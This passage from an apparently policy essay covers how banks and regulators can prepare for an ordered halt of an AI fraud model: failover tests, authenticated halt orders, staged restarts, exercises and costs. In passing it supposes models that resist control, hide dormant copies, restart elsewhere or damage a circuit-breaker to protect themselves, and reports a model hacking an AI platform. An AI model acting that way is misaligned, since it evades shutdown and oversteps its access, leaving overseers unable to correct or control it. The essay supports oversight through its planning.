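| Failover | No copy starts anywhere in 24 hours | Any copy starts, even for a minute |
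| Payments | The fallback starts within 90 minutes and the queue clears within six hours | Payments are still waiting after six hours |
| Other services | The ledger and customer accounts stay up | Either goes down |
| Expiry | The model stays off until a named person restarts it | Software restarts it when the order expires |

The 90 minutes follow from the bank's capacity. With the older method, the queue from each payday hour without screening takes three hours to clear. The queue from a 90-minute gap takes four and a half hours, so the gap and the clearing together use up exactly the six hours available.

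A bank should count the test as failed if even one copy restarts, even if it passes every other check. Many banks would probably miss the hidden copy the first time, and it is much better to learn this in a test than during a real halt.

### What regulators can arrange in advance

#### An agreement with whoever orders the halt

The minister knows which model or site is dangerous but has to learn from financial supervisors which banks depend on which suppliers. A standing agreement could commit supervisors to tell the minister, within perhaps 30 minutes, which payment systems and clearing houses use a site. It should also settle who warns the banks, who grants exemptions and who receives reports of attempted restarts. Supervisors have confidentiality duties, so the agreement must identify the legal exception that lets them share this information. If there is none, the legislature would have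 to create one.

Bank supervisors also need to pass warnings to the officials responsible for AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. An EU bank has only four hours after it classifies an incident as major, so its supervisor may hear about a problem with an AI model well before the AI officials do.

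#### Guidance that obedience is not a breach

British regulators have a convenient opportunity to reassure banks. They are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance about how existing rules apply to cyber risk, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). They could add a paragraph such as:

> A firm does not breach its continuity duties by stopping a system when a binding order requires the firm or its supplier to stop it. This protection covers only disruption that reasonable preparation would not have avoided. The firm should not start the system elsewhere while the order is in force.

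The last sentence would discourage a bank from restarting the model when the order binds only its cloud company. In the EU, the supervisory authorities could publish a similar answer, as ESMA did for the kill function. This would reassure banks, but creating a defence that binds courts would require amending the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

#### Channels that defeat forged orders

Under the algorithmic trading rules, trading firms must ensure that regulators can always reach the staff who monitor their algorithms, and must periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. A bank could build on this by registering two officers with its supervisor to handle halt orders. When an order arrived, one officer would call the ministry on a number agreed beforehand and check a code, and the other would confirm it. The call would help expose a forged order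 sent by someone who had broken into the bank's email, because that person could not answer the ministry's phone.

Officials should authenticate the message that lifts the order in the same way, because a forged release would help a dangerous model, or a person misusing it, more than a forged halt would. The op-ed *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* proposes authenticated analogue methods such as radio. These make sense for large data centres and power companies, since a capable model might control email and internet telephones, but it would be excessive to extend them to every small bank.

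#### A staged restart

Before any emergency, officials can publish the order in which computing would restart after a halt. Tenants with no connection to the halted model would return first, followed by other AI models on the same chips. The halted model would return last, once investigators were satisfied that its fault had been repaired.

Trading firms must set limits on the number and value of an algorithm's orders before deploying it. A bank could take a similar approach when reintroducing its fraud model after a halt. It might start with 1% of payments, or 18,000 an hour on payday, while the older method still made the final decision. If the two methods disagreed no more often than expected, the bank could raise the share to 10% and then restore the model fully.

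#### What needs new rules

These steps mostly bind banks and supervisors, not the companies that run the machines. Cloud companies and AI developers can prepare voluntarily or by contract, but a general duty to keep a working stop procedure would need legislation, such as the preparation duties and drills in Britain's proposed last-resort clause. A useful rule could borrow from Article 12 and require a cloud company to be able to stop any or all copies of a model it hosts and trace each copy to a customer. The EU would also have to amend its recovery scenarios if it wanted every bank to plan for an official halt.

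### Exercises and emergency-response proposals

British authorities have started to rehearse similar events. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and authorities, simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. In December the authorities plan to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable models. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England will add frontier AI to its 2027 operational resilience stress test.

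These exercises concern cyber incidents and outages, in which everyone wants the service restored. An ordered halt requires different habits, because the same engineers have to restore payments and keep the model off. Organisers could start with the "precautionary shutdown of a shared service", which the Bank of England's July report lists among the events that could disrupt many firms at once. They could then add a minister who forbids the restart. The case for this has grown stronger. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have further illustrated how hard AI agents are to control.

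In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022. That would help customers during a halt, as long as the second bank did not rely on the same model. Breeden also asks whether important firms need completely separate failover systems. These would be valuable for payments, as long as they left out the fraud model.

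Researchers have also proposed plans for loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that failures of advanced models could disrupt essential services. They find no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommend that developers set escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. Their advice on containment is mainly for developers, researchers and governments, so a hospital or bank that loses access to a model would still need its own plan.

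China has gone further towards a common scale. Zhang and colleagues describe official guidelines from September 2025 that sort generative AI incidents into four severity levels and divide their handling into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. A minister and a bank supervisor could use such a scale to agree in advance at which level they must call each other.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, discusses essential services in the most detail. He argues that governments will be readier to order a shutdown if they know that society can withstand it, and he gives priority to food, medicines and the power supply. This is plausible, though not an empirical finding, because a minister who expects hospitals to fail will hesitate. He also recommends more redundancy in the power supply, but this could make a halt harder to enforce if the extra capacity also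 served data centres.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly. If a model resists control, he would keep each measure in place until somebody had verified that the threat was gone, because the model might have hidden dormant copies. A bank therefore needs a fallback that can last for weeks, even if it expects most halts to end within hours.

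### Objections to a built-in stop

An attacker who could trigger a prepared halt might shut down a bank's fraud screening without breaking into the model. This danger already exists because administrators can switch off most machines, but preparation could concentrate it in one place. Trading firms must identify, limit and monitor the people with critical access to their systems, and the same precautions would help here. It would also be safer for the minister to send an authenticated order to an engineer than to hold a remote switch. This would delay the halt by some minutes, which seems acceptable when a false alarm could stop wages from being paid.

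Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised circuit-breaker should disconnect the system by default. This prevents a model from protecting itself by damaging the breaker, but it also lets a human attacker cause an outage the same way. Our bank should apply the default to its fraud model, which has a fallback, and keep the controls for its payment ledger separate.

Governments could also abuse the power, for instance by halting a newspaper's servers or punishing a developer that had criticised them. Preparation makes an abusive order quicker to carry out, and delay sometimes protects people. Preparation gives a government no new legal authority, however, and a bank can use the call to the ministry to ask for the order's legal basis, scope and end date. A judgment after the event, as with France's TikTok block, is a weak remedy. A better safeguard would be to send every order automatically to the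 financial supervisor and a judge, with a hearing within days.

If firms and regulators don't prepare for a halt, governments will improvise one. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reports that US lawmakers were preparing a bill on emergency shutdowns within two days of OpenAI's July disclosure that a model had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Chatham House argues that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably take too long, and recommends ready-made tools for specific situations. Legislators also have more time to write safeguards before an emergency than during one.

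The cost of fallback capacity is harder to dismiss. Haranas cites New Relic's estimate that a high-impact outage costs businesses an average of $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a fallback that costs $2 million a year pays for itself if it prevents about 65 minutes of outage. But New Relic sells software-monitoring tools, and an average can be high even when many outages cost far less. In an Uptime Institute survey that Haranas also cites, 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. At $100,000 each, the same fallback would have to prevent 20 outages a year to break even.

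A bank should pay for fallbacks only where an outage would do serious harm. It can let its chat service stop and ask customers to call, but it should keep a second way to screen payments, which would also help in an ordinary outage. An older screening method that runs on ordinary servers should cost much less than a second set of AI chips, and the halted model could not restart on those servers.
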